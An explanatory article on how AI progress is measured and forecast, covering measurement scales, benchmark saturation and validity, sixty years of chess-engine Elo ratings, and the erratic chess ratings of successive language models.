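# Measuring and Forecasting AI Progress Across Many Different Tasks

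## What a forecast of progress needs from a measurement

Measuring AI progress means assigning numbers to what AI systems can do, so that people can compare this year's systems with earlier ones. Forecasts use those numbers to estimate what later systems will be able to do.

How hard it is to measure progress depends on the system. A chess engine, such as Stockfish, takes a chess position and picks a move. The results of games between engines are used to calculate a single number for each engine, its Elo rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how the players will score against each other. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, takes in text and writes text in reply. A user can ask the same model to summarise a report, write a joke and play a game of chess, and it will attempt all three. The chess game ends in a win, loss or draw, but a reader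 who knows the report has to judge the summary, and an audience has to judge the joke. Even then, the three outcomes don't determine how much the model's chess would have to improve to make up for a worse joke.

Language models can do many different tasks, but specialised programs have outperformed them at some. In August 2025, Google opened a public arena where language models play strategy games against one another. According to its announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the chess program Stockfish, which cannot summarise text, would have beaten every leading language model of the day.

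One model can attempt many different tasks because of how developers train it. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and run a huge amount of text through it. At each point the network predicts the next fragment of text, and the training program adjusts the numbers to make the right fragment slightly more likely. The text includes reports with their summaries, jokes with their punchlines and chess games in notation, so as the network gets better at prediction it also gains some skill at all of these, without anyone writing a program for any of them. Developers then refine the model in a stage called post-training, for instance by giving it examples of good answers or rewarding it when its code passes a test. A growing share of recent improvement comes from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account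 of an international scientific review. Because developers choose what to refine, a model can get much better at one task while barely improving at another.

A *task* is a piece of work that a system can do well or badly, such as summarising a report or winning a game. A *metric* is a rule that turns performance on a task into a number. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. Its metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it equals the stored one. A *trend* is the pattern in the scores of successive models when plotted against their release dates, and *extrapolation* is continuing that pattern past the last point.

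### Order, intervals and ratios

The conclusions an extrapolation can support depend on the type of scale used to measure progress. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales into types, three of which matter for forecasting.

An *ordinal scale* gives only the order of things. The finishing order of a race doesn't show whether the winner was a stride ahead of the runner-up or a whole lap. On an *interval scale*, equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured. For example, going from 10 to 15 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 25. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the freezing point of water. A *ratio scale* has a true zero, so multiples are meaningful too. A runner who needs 20 seconds for 100 metres takes twice as long as one who needs 10.

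A ranking is enough to show that model B is better than model A. To show that progress is speeding up, we also need to measure whether the improvement from B to C is larger than the improvement from A to B.

Suppose three models, released a year apart, answer 50%, 80% and 95% of a benchmark's questions correctly. Measured by accuracy, progress slowed, because the first gain was 30 points and the second was 15. But the error rate fell by a factor of 2.5, from 50% to 20%, and then by a factor of four, from 20% to 5%, so progress sped up by that measure. Both measures rank the models in the same order, but they differ in which improvements count as equal, and the ranking alone isn't enough to choose between them.

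An ordinal scale allows any relabelling $x \to f(x)$ in which $f$ always increases, so a relabelling can stretch one gap and shrink the next. An interval scale allows only $f(x) = ax + b$ with $a > 0$. This multiplies every gap by $a$, since $f(C) - f(B) = a(C - B)$, so the larger of two gaps stays larger. The claim that one system is "twice as capable" as another requires a ratio scale, which allows only $f(x) = ax$ with $a > 0$.

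Benchmark scores pass the strictest of these tests as counts of right answers, since twenty right answers are twice as many as ten. But a forecaster usually wants to know about mathematical or coding ability, for which right answers are only evidence. Stevens's own table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores as ordinal, alongside street numbers and the hardness of minerals. Lewis (2026) applies the point to AI in *General capability*, arguing that anyone who says progress is exponential, or has hit a wall, needs an interval scale of capability. Lewis thinks no existing measure supplies one.

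The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected that people who use Stevens's types to guide data analysis ignore both the original criticisms and decades of later work. Many researchers average ordinal data anyway, and the results are often sound because the steps, though unequal, tend to be roughly similar in size. That seems a fair defence of taking an average, but it is a much weaker defence of a claim about acceleration, which depends on the relative size of the steps.

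Whether AI progress appears to be speeding up depends heavily on the axis used to plot it. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, took four measures of capability and fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then tested how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures had accelerated, apparently with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The trend among reasoning models was roughly two to three times as steep as among other models.

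One of those three measures was the time horizon from the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI took its logarithm before fitting anything, which made progress roughly linear. On that scale, steady doubling is a straight line, and "accelerated" means faster than steady doubling. In plain minutes, steady doubling is already acceleration, because each doubling adds more minutes than the last. So people who think in minutes can look at the same measurements as people who think in doublings and disagree about when progress sped up, or whether it was also speeding up in the earlier years.

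### Four conditions for extending a trend

Carrying a trend line forward is reasonable when four things hold:

1. Each point on the line measures the same thing.
2. The unit keeps its meaning from one end of the line to the other.
3. The scale has room left at the top.
4. The number tracks what the forecaster cares about.

Sprint times meet the first two conditions almost automatically, because the track stays 100 metres long and the length of a second doesn't change. AI benchmarks have the problem with units described above, and they fail each of the other conditions in a different way.

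A forecast needs scores that measure the same thing over time. Benchmarks tend not to last long enough to provide them. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from Second Thoughts, explains that once models learn to ace a benchmark, somebody writes a harder one whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so there is no long trend line to draw. A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real open-source software projects, in which a model has to write code that fixes a reported issue. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports a significant upgrade in February 2026 to the scaffold, the software through which a model works on the code. If Epoch AI's scores jump across that date, part of the jump may come from the new scaffold.

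Who runs the test seems to matter less, at least on GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions. Epoch AI compared the scores developers reported for their models with those from its own standardised runs, and most agreed closely.

**Room at the top.** The hardest part of GPQA, called GPQA Diamond, is a good example of a scale running out. It has 198 multiple-choice questions at graduate level. Experts with PhDs get 65% of them right and skilled non-experts only 34%, even with access to the web, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. The results in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard from another evaluation company, run from the days when models did little better than guess:

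| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 50.3% |
| o1 | 73.2% |
| o3 | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (February 2026) | 95.5% |

Guessing among four options would give a score of 25%. A straight line through the scores of GPT-4o and o3, which came out in April 2025, reaches the maximum of 100% in autumn 2025 and keeps rising. The actual scores flattened. On 1 September 2026, the February preview still held first place on the Vals AI leaderboard, with GPT-5.6 Sol a quarter of a point behind, or half a question out of 198 (half-questions are possible because Vals AI asks each model the questions in two ways). The top seventeen models were within about three points, or six questions, of each other. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

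The name for this is *saturation*: systems score so near a benchmark's maximum that it no longer tells them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the idea into a formula. They take the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$, and divide it by the uncertainty that comes from having only so many questions:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

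The index $S$ runs from 0 to 1 and is close to 1 when the gap between the leading models is small relative to the uncertainty. For GPQA Diamond on the Vals AI leaderboard, the gap is 1.5 points and the uncertainty is about 8.4 points, so $S$ is about 0.97. Of the 60 language benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had an $S$ of 0.7 or above, their threshold for high saturation.

The finding that about half of the benchmarks are saturated depends on a setting in the formula, though the ranking of benchmarks by saturation is fairly solid. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the formula treats a benchmark of $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. If all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond get full weight, its saturation score drops to about 0.64, which is only "moderate", even though the gap between its leaders is still within the noise. When Akhtar and colleagues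 made the same change across their whole sample, the ranking barely moved (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category.

Saturation was lower in benchmarks with more questions and appeared somewhat higher in older ones. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, so the evidence is weak either way.

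Leading models' scores can also bunch together well below the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a new kind of model may end it. Scores that level off at 40% might reflect a real limit of current models, whereas scores that level off at 95% mostly reflect how little room the benchmark has left to measure improvement. If a benchmark really does capture a skill, scores near the maximum mean that models have the skill, so saturation is not always a defect.

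**Tracking what the forecaster cares about.** A benchmark has *construct validity* to the extent that its score measures the ability its makers want it to measure. GSM8K's score, for example, is useful to the extent that its word problems are a good test of "multi-step mathematical reasoning". It is easy to choose a test that doesn't quite measure the intended ability. Bean and colleagues point to AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. The researchers reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts, and found that only about half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

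SWE-bench Verified shows how flawed problems can make a slowdown in scores look like a slowdown in coding ability. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Some tests, for example, required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score roughly 84%, so the leading models had far less room to improve than the distance to 100% suggests.

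The engineers also found that every leading model they tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem wording, which had been in its training data. OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right, at least ten of the 80 points came from broken tasks, since sound tasks can account for at most 70. Some of the broken tasks have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix.

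## Chess engines: one task and one number

Chess engines are the AI systems most likely to meet those four conditions. An engine has one task, the rules have stayed the same for the whole history of computing, and every game ends in a result that nobody needs to judge. Chess programs have also had ratings since the 1960s, a long record for AI.

### How Elo ratings work

The Elo rating takes its name from its designer, Arpad Elo. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as zero. If player A has rating $R_a$ and player B has rating $R_b$, A's expected score per game is

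$$E_a = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}$$

Suppose A's rating is 200 points higher than B's. The exponent is then −0.5, and $10^{-0.5}$ is about 0.316, so A's expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. In 100 games, A should score about 76 points. The same calculation for other gaps gives:

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Points scored for each point conceded |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 |
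| 200 | 76% | 3.2 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 |

The last column shows why Elo is more than a ranking. Rearranging the formula gives $E_a/(1-E_a) = 10^{(R_a-R_b)/400}$, so a player rated 400 points higher is always expected to score ten times as much as their opponent, whether the players are beginners or champions. Gaps also add up, so if A outscores B by 3.2 to 1 and B outscores C by the same margin, A should outscore C by about 10 to 1. Games between A and C can show whether this prediction is wrong, a check that benchmark percentages don't offer.

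After a game, A's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual score $S$ and the expected one:

$$R_a' = R_a + K(S - E_a)$$

The constant $K$ sets how fast ratings change. With $K = 10$, a player who is 200 points stronger than their opponent gains 2.4 points for a win, and loses 2.6 for a draw and 7.6 for a defeat. FIDE, the world chess federation, makes $K$ four times as large for young or new players as for those who have ever reached 2,400, as Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*.

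A particular version of an engine doesn't improve with practice, so the volunteers who run engine rating lists can calculate all the ratings at once from all the games. One of these lists, CEGT, was based on about 2.1 million games in February 2026 (Schüle, 2026). It rated Stockfish 18 at 3,612, plus or minus 11 points.

### Sixty years of ratings

On the human scale, an average club player is rated about 1,500 and a grandmaster 2,500 or more. The highest rating any human has reached is 2,882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014.

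MacHack VI, the first program to enter a human tournament, drew one game and lost four in 1966, earning a rating of 1,243, according to *Computers and Chess*. In the early 1980s two programs passed 2,200, the informal threshold for a master. Deep Thought, built at Carnegie Mellon University, was the first machine to beat a grandmaster in regulation play and reached a rating of 2,552. Its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, lost a match to world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won the 1997 rematch 3.5 to 2.5.

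Deep Blue was a supercomputer with custom chess chips, and programs for home computers took longer to reach its level. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rates programs by having them play one another on standard hardware. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts from the SSDF list for 1984, when the top program had a rating of 1,631, and finds that the top program had passed the best humans by 2005. By July 2020 the top rating was 3,558, as Grace (2020) reports in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. That is an average gain of about 54 points a year since 1984. According to DeepMind, its program AlphaZero, which taught itself chess by playing against itself, had a rating just below 3,500 in 2017. If DeepMind's scale roughly agrees with the SSDF's, AlphaZero was close to the existing trend, despite the great impression it made at the time.

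Other estimates of the pace are a little lower. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found an average gain of 37.6 points a year between 1957 and 2019. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, put it at around 50 points a year over four decades.

These records are messier than the smooth averages suggest. MacHack's rating of 1,243 was based on only five games, and *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) puts an early version of the same program at around 1,500. Some of the later jumps came from changes made by the people running the lists. In 2008 the SSDF moved to faster computers at about the same time as it added a much stronger program, Rybka 3, and both changes raised the top rating. In 2012 the leading engines on the CEGT list all dropped by about 200 points. Grace points out that this can't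 have been a real decline, because the previous year's software still existed.

### Faster computers or better programs

An engine looks ahead through moves and replies, then scores the positions it reaches. If it considers $b$ moves at each step, looking $d$ steps ahead means examining about $b^d$ positions. Multiplying the computing power by ten therefore adds a fixed number of steps, $1/\log_{10} b$, however far ahead the engine already looks. In the 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson played versions of his chess machine, Belle, against each other at different search depths, and each extra step added about 200 Elo points. If that held at every depth, exponential growth in computing power would raise Elo linearly.

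Better software makes $b$ smaller. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, but an engine can ignore any line that cannot affect its choice. Regan explains that this cuts the effective number to about six, and that searching unpromising moves less deeply can bring it below two.

Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, and that computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings. I expect these figures overstate the role of hardware, because software was improving over the same decades, and any software gains that coincided with faster computers are counted as gains from computing power.

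Grace estimated from the literature how much a doubling of hardware should add to an engine's rating and attributed the rest of the gains to software. The estimates were very noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the gains.

A more direct test is to run an old program on a new computer. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) reports this test for two pairs of programs. Stockfish 3, from 2013, was 379 points behind Stockfish 13, from 2021. Computers became about eight times faster between those years, and giving Stockfish 3 that much more computing power closed 189 points of the gap, or half. The other old program, Rebel 6, was rated 2,415 on a 1990s Pentium. On a modern server, it drew 18 of 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 and lost the rest, which put it 941 points behind. The full gap, with Rebel 6 on its old computer and Stockfish 13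 on a new one, was 1,215 points, so hardware accounted for only 274 points, or 23%.

The share falls over longer periods because extra computing power has diminishing returns. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, halving Stockfish 8's computing power lowered its rating by 14 points at the fastest setting and 335 points at the slowest.

The split between hardware and software also depends on the unit. Stockfish 13 could match Rebel using 0.026 seconds per move, compared with Rebel's 21 seconds, so its better software was equivalent to having about 800 times as much computing power. Hardware had become about 200 times faster. Measured in multiples of computing power, hardware's share of the improvement is $\log 200 / \log(200 \times 800)$, or 44%, almost twice its share in Elo points.

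A forecaster can extend the Elo trend without settling how much hardware and software each contributed, as long as both keep improving. The split matters once either slows, and Thompson and colleagues warn that hardware progress is already slowing. Software can also improve in jumps. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) shows a jump for Stockfish in 2020, when its developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions.

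### Forecasts with and without ratings

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their reasons, which were the speed of research and recent achievements. One computer designed small electric motors, one played a fair game of checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. None of this measured how far the programs were from champion level or how quickly they were improving. Near the end of the ten years, the chess program MacHack was losing to amateurs, and the prediction took 40 years to come true.

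Simon stood by his predictions. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would have made them again.

In 1968 the AI researcher John McCarthy told David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy bet £500 that it wouldn't. He won the bet in 1978, when the program CHESS 4.7 scored only 1.5 points against him in a six-game match. In 1989 he lost all four games to Deep Thought. Judgement could produce a correct forecast, as Levy's did, but the two sides had no shared way to work out who was more likely to win.

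Ratings make it possible to estimate when chess programs will catch up with the best humans, using the size of the gap and the rate at which it is closing. L. Stephen Coles made this estimate in 1994 in *Computer Chess*, published in Dr. Dobb's. The best programs had been gaining about 40 points a year and the best humans about two. Coles extended both trends and found that they met in 1997, at a rating of about 2,820.

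That was the year Deep Blue won, but the forecast was partly lucky. The same article rates the strongest program of the day at just over 2,550, and a program gaining 40 points a year from there would have reached the human line in about 2000. That three-year error would still have been much smaller than Simon and Newell's 30-year error. Coles then set the trend aside and argued that Deep Blue's many parallel processors might bring the date forward to 1994, which was less accurate than the trend's forecast.

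Even with ratings to extrapolate from, experts disagreed about whether the trend would continue. In 1990 the computer scientist Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded from their experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. The Deep Thought team projected that deeper search would lead to a rating of 3,400. Regan judges that Deep Blue's strength fell between the two projections. Later, when the top computers had caught up with the top grandmasters, the chess statistician Jeff Sonas saw no evidence that they were about to pull ahead (quoted in Coding Horror's *Chess*), but they did so within a few years.

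Ratings showed how far chess engines were from champion level and how fast they were improving, so people could estimate when an engine would get there. People could also notice early that a forecast was going wrong. Someone who expected a computer champion by 1967 could have seen from MacHack's rating that it was more than 1,000 points short.

### How chess fares on the four conditions

Chess does well on the first condition, that each point on the line measures the same thing, because old programs can still play new ones. Computers and time limits change, but list managers can correct for these changes. For example, the CCRL list adjusts its time limits to the speed of one particular processor, according to *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026).

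The second condition, a unit that keeps its meaning, is harder to meet because a rating depends on the pool of players. Stockfish 18 is rated 3,612 on the CEGT list, 3,803 on a hobbyist list from SCCT (2026), and 4,103 in *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026), on a list for a chess variant with shuffled starting positions. Much of this difference is harmless because the Elo formula uses only the gaps between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player on a list changes no prediction. But an engine's rating is a poor guide to how it would score against a human. For this reason, Stefan Pohl Computer Chess (2026) calls its numbers "Celo", short for computer Elo.

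The problem is bigger when the pool of opponents changes the size of the gaps between ratings. In the Stockfish team's own tests, which play new versions against old ones, Stockfish 13 was 631 points ahead of Stockfish 3. On the CCRL list, where both played many other engines, the gap was 379 points, the figure hippke used. If a forecaster switched from the CCRL scale to the Stockfish team's scale partway through a trend, progress would appear to become about two-thirds faster even if its actual rate had not changed.

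The third condition is room at the top. Elo has no fixed maximum like a benchmark's 100%, but frequent draws can limit how high ratings go. Almost everyone believes that perfect play from the normal starting position leads to a draw, and the top engines now mostly draw from there. Regan points out that if an engine can draw at least half its games against any opponent, it scores at least 25%, so no opponent's rating can be more than 191 points higher on the basis of those games. If it can draw 90% of them, the limit is only 35 points.

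Testers get around this by starting games from positions that favour one side and having the engines play each position twice, once from each side. Stockfish's developers report that version 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18 and won more than three times as many of these pairs of games as it lost. This keeps the differences visible, but the engines start from positions they might never have reached by themselves. The measured gain also depends heavily on the test. Stockfish's developers reported a gain of up to 46 points for version 18 over version 17, while SCCT found a difference of three points, within its margin of error.

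These faults matter much more for some claims than for others. A shift of 200 points, like the one on the CEGT list, equals about four years of progress at the historical rate, which is enough to invalidate a claim that progress sped up last year. It matters much less for a trend that covers nearly 2,000 points over 36 years, or for a forecast that only needs to be right to within a few years.

The fourth condition is that the number tracks what the forecaster cares about. Elo is close to ideal for forecasting when a computer would beat the world champion, because it predicts results. It is a less complete measure of chess skill. Regan also rated players by comparing their moves with a strong engine's choices. By that measure, Deep Blue played better than Kasparov in the 1996 match that it lost, at 2,915 to 2,610, although the margins of error were about 200 points each. An engine can also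 win by avoiding mistakes, without playing moves that a human would find instructive or beautiful. Chess players do agree on who won, whereas users whose votes rank chatbots with a similar formula sometimes disagree.

Elo is a much poorer guide to AI in general. Coles expected Deep Blue's victory to mean little for the rest of the field, because its brute-force search wouldn't carry over to problems such as robotics. Coles also warned that the next challenges, including natural language and common-sense reasoning, had no ready-made scale like the one for chess. Researchers would have to work out how to measure progress on them.

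## A general-purpose system: many tasks and no single line

Even if every task had a scale as good as Elo, a language model would still have a separate score for each task. The list of those scores is its *capability profile*. Unlike two different Elo ratings, two different profiles can't always be ranked.

Take some invented scores for three models that write summaries, tell jokes and play chess:

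| Task | Metric | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Share that readers accept as accurate and complete | 90% | 80% | 93% |
| Jokes | Share that make a test audience laugh | 20% | 35% | 25% |
| Chess | Elo rating | 1,200 | 1,800 | 1,300 |

Model C beats model A at all three tasks, so C is better however much the user values each one. Model B tells funnier jokes than A and plays much stronger chess, but readers accept fewer of its summaries. Ranking A and B therefore requires a judgement of how much each task matters. More careful testing wouldn't settle the ranking, because the scores aren't in doubt.

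Let $w_s$, $w_j$ and $w_c$ be the value of one extra point on summaries, jokes and chess. Model B is better than model A overall when

$$15w_j + 600w_c > 10w_s$$

For someone who never plays chess ($w_c = 0$) and values a point on jokes as much as a point on summaries, B wins 15 to 10. For someone who also never plays chess but values a point on summaries twice as much as a point on jokes, A wins 20 to 15. This sum still assumes that every point on a given scale is worth the same, which is the interval-scale problem again.

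One model is less likely to beat another on every task when the list of tasks is longer. If two models each had an even chance of winning each task, independently of the other tasks, one of them would win all three tasks on a short list a quarter of the time, but all ten on a longer list only about once in 500 comparisons. Real models' scores on different tasks tend to rise together, so one model wins every task more often than that.

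### Which tasks belong on the list

A profile also depends on how someone divides up the tasks. Chess could be one entry or three: openings, tactics and endgames. With three entries, a strong chess model wins three tasks instead of one without playing any better. The rules of chess define what counts as a game, but no similar rules define what counts as a task for a system that will attempt almost any request.

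*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, considers three sources for a list of what to measure. One is psychology, which divides human cognition into ten to twenty broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory. This list is short enough to read at a glance, but it may leave out skills that models have but people don't, and it isn't clear that a model's scores on these abilities predict how well it does practical work.

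Lists of practical skills are closer to actual work, but they vary widely in length. O\*NET, a US government database, has 232 work activities, while its European counterpart, ESCO, has about 14,000 skills. Shortening such a list means choosing what to drop, and the list will also change as the job market does.

The third option is to look at what people use AI for. This has obvious appeal for policymakers, but Morris and colleagues point out that it will always lag behind. People don't keep asking a model to do things it is bad at, so a list based on usage would tend to miss its weaknesses until they had gone away.

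### Chess as one entry in the profile

Chess has a good metric, so we can follow this one entry in the profile through several generations of language models. Their record looks nothing like the long climb of the chess engines.

Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* describes a January 2020 game between the blog's author, Scott Alexander, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A programmer, Shawn Presser, had further trained GPT-2 on written records of chess games, and it played by predicting the next move as text. Alexander, who played chess once every couple of years, won. GPT-2 played openings well but handled anything unfamiliar badly. It lost its queen because Alexander's moves happened to resemble a standard opening and it gave the standard reply, which was a blunder in that position. Because of the extra training, the game was only partly a test of a general-purpose system.

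In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues text instead of holding a conversation. Slatton (2023) reported that it played chess at around 1,800 Elo, after an earlier attempt to get GPT-4 to play at 1,000 had "totally failed". Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, also found that GPT-4 couldn't get through a game without illegal moves, but that the new model won. The new model was weaker than GPT-4 in most other respects.

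Carlini's experiments suggest that the new model had an unusual kind of chess skill. It received the moves so far and predicted how the record would continue, which usually meant a good move, since most games people post online are good. But when Carlini began with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings the king out on the second move, the model made the same terrible move in reply. It also solved only half as many puzzles when Carlini reached the same positions through an implausible series of moves, which would have made no difference to a chess engine.

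The chat models could play better chess than their results suggested, apparently because recasting the game as a conversation had hidden much of their skill. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarises tests by the blogger Dynomight, who got GPT-4o to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The most effective techniques were showing it three examples and having it repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next.

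The chess skill probably came from a choice about training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper, mentions that GPT-4's training text included chess games, but only those by players rated 1,800 or higher. Willison thinks this explains why no other company's models had shown any talent for chess by then. But OpenAI was building a chat product, and the switch to chat made its models worse at chess.

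### Jumps, stalls and falls

ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an independent leaderboard, covers more than 130 combinations of model and setting. The models play one another and engines with known ratings on Lichess, a chess website, and a model forfeits the game on its second illegal move. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is rated 1,643, a program that picks legal moves at random is rated 400, and GPT-4 is rated 6. GPT-4 is below the random program largely because 13% of its first attempts at a move were illegal.

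OpenAI's later models, at their "high" setting for how long to reason before answering, had these ratings in November 2026:

| Model | Released | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 1,430 | 1,277 to 1,582 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 1,072 | 882 to 1,261 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 1,148 | 956 to 1,339 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 378 | 258 to 498 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 1,587 | 1,416 to 1,758 |
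| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1,996 | 1,895 to 2,096 |

The drop from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was 770 points, equal to about 14 years of progress at the historical rate for chess engines. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The number of games is small, but the two intervals are far apart, and GPT-5.5 also scored between 460 and 530 at its other reasoning settings.

ChessBenchLLM doesn't give a cause. Most plausibly, OpenAI was working on other things and either didn't notice the loss or didn't mind it. Stockfish's developers would catch a 770-point loss in testing, before release, but a company that sells a general-purpose model can release it despite such a loss if the model is better at the work customers pay for.

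Progress on the chess leaderboard also stalled for a long time. No language model passed gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and none of OpenAI's did until September 2026. Judged by its best chess rating, OpenAI would have appeared to make no progress for three years, even though its scores on GPQA Diamond nearly tripled over the first part of that period.

Google's chess ratings, by contrast, jumped from 345 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1,963 for Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months later. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* presents the improvement over the 2.5 generation as a sign of how fast models are progressing. Given OpenAI's record, a jump in chess seems like weak evidence about anything but chess. The 1,963 rating also applies only to Gemini 3 Pro's "high" reasoning setting. At "medium", the model is rated 623.

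Gemini 4 Carbon is the highest-rated language model on the leaderboard at 2,243, but its rating is based on only 13 games and isn't clearly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2,178. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) puts Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2,201 on a Lichess scale where the median grandmaster has 2,730. By the Elo formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score between four and five points in 100 games against that grandmaster.

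The two sets of tests give Gemini 3.1 Pro very similar ratings but differ by almost 500 points on GPT-5.6 Sol, which Bhaskar and colleagues put at 2,071. Older models show similar discrepancies. *LLM CHESS* (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 a rating of 758 at its low reasoning setting, against 1,334 on ChessBenchLLM. Saplin found that GPT-4 Turbo did better than the newer GPT-4o, while ChessBenchLLM ranks GPT-4o higher. Opponents, instructions and reasoning time all differ between these tests, so a language model's chess rating depends partly on the set-up.

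### Whether calling an engine counts

A language model that can run other programs could send each chess position to Stockfish, a free chess engine, and copy its move. The model's results would immediately improve by well over 1,000 rating points, but it isn't obvious whether the model would have become better at chess.

Whether people may use tools depends on the setting. A grandmaster who consults an engine during a game is cheating, but accountants are expected to use spreadsheets. Kaggle, which hosts Google's Game Arena, followed the chess rule. Its 2025 event, where o3 won the exhibition tournament, allowed "no tools, no move validation", Chessdom reported. Morris and colleagues distinguish the *model* from the *system*, which includes the model's tools and interface. Their method compares the model with unaided people, though they accept that both have tools in practice.

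Whether to count a model's use of tools, such as a chess engine, depends on what is being forecast. A forecast of what customers will be able to get done should include the tools, and the model deserves some credit for calling the engine at the right time and reading its output correctly. But that is skill at using chess software, and it would be poor evidence that the model could plan ahead in a new game that has no engine. Either rule can produce a usable trend, as long as the same rule is used throughout.

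Some systems don't fit either rule. Bhaskar and colleagues joined a small language model to a neural network that already played chess at a nearly superhuman level. Extra layers feed the network's internal calculations into the language model while it writes, so the language model doesn't call the network as a tool. The combined system, QUEEN, explains its moves in English and has a chess rating of 2,697.

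Much of that strength depends on the chess network. Early in training, the combined system had a rating of 1,782, while a version given a written description of the board instead of the network's calculations had a rating of only 514. But QUEEN doesn't simply copy the network, since it chose a different move 54% of the time in positions with at least five almost equally good moves. The best rating for a language model in these tests is about 500 points higher if QUEEN counts as a language model rather than as a chess engine with commentary.

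### Measuring jaggedness

*Jaggedness* is unevenness in a capability profile, usually judged against human abilities. The term comes from a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues. As Morris and colleagues summarise it, the tasks AI could do weren't reliably the ones people found easy. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised the word in 2024.

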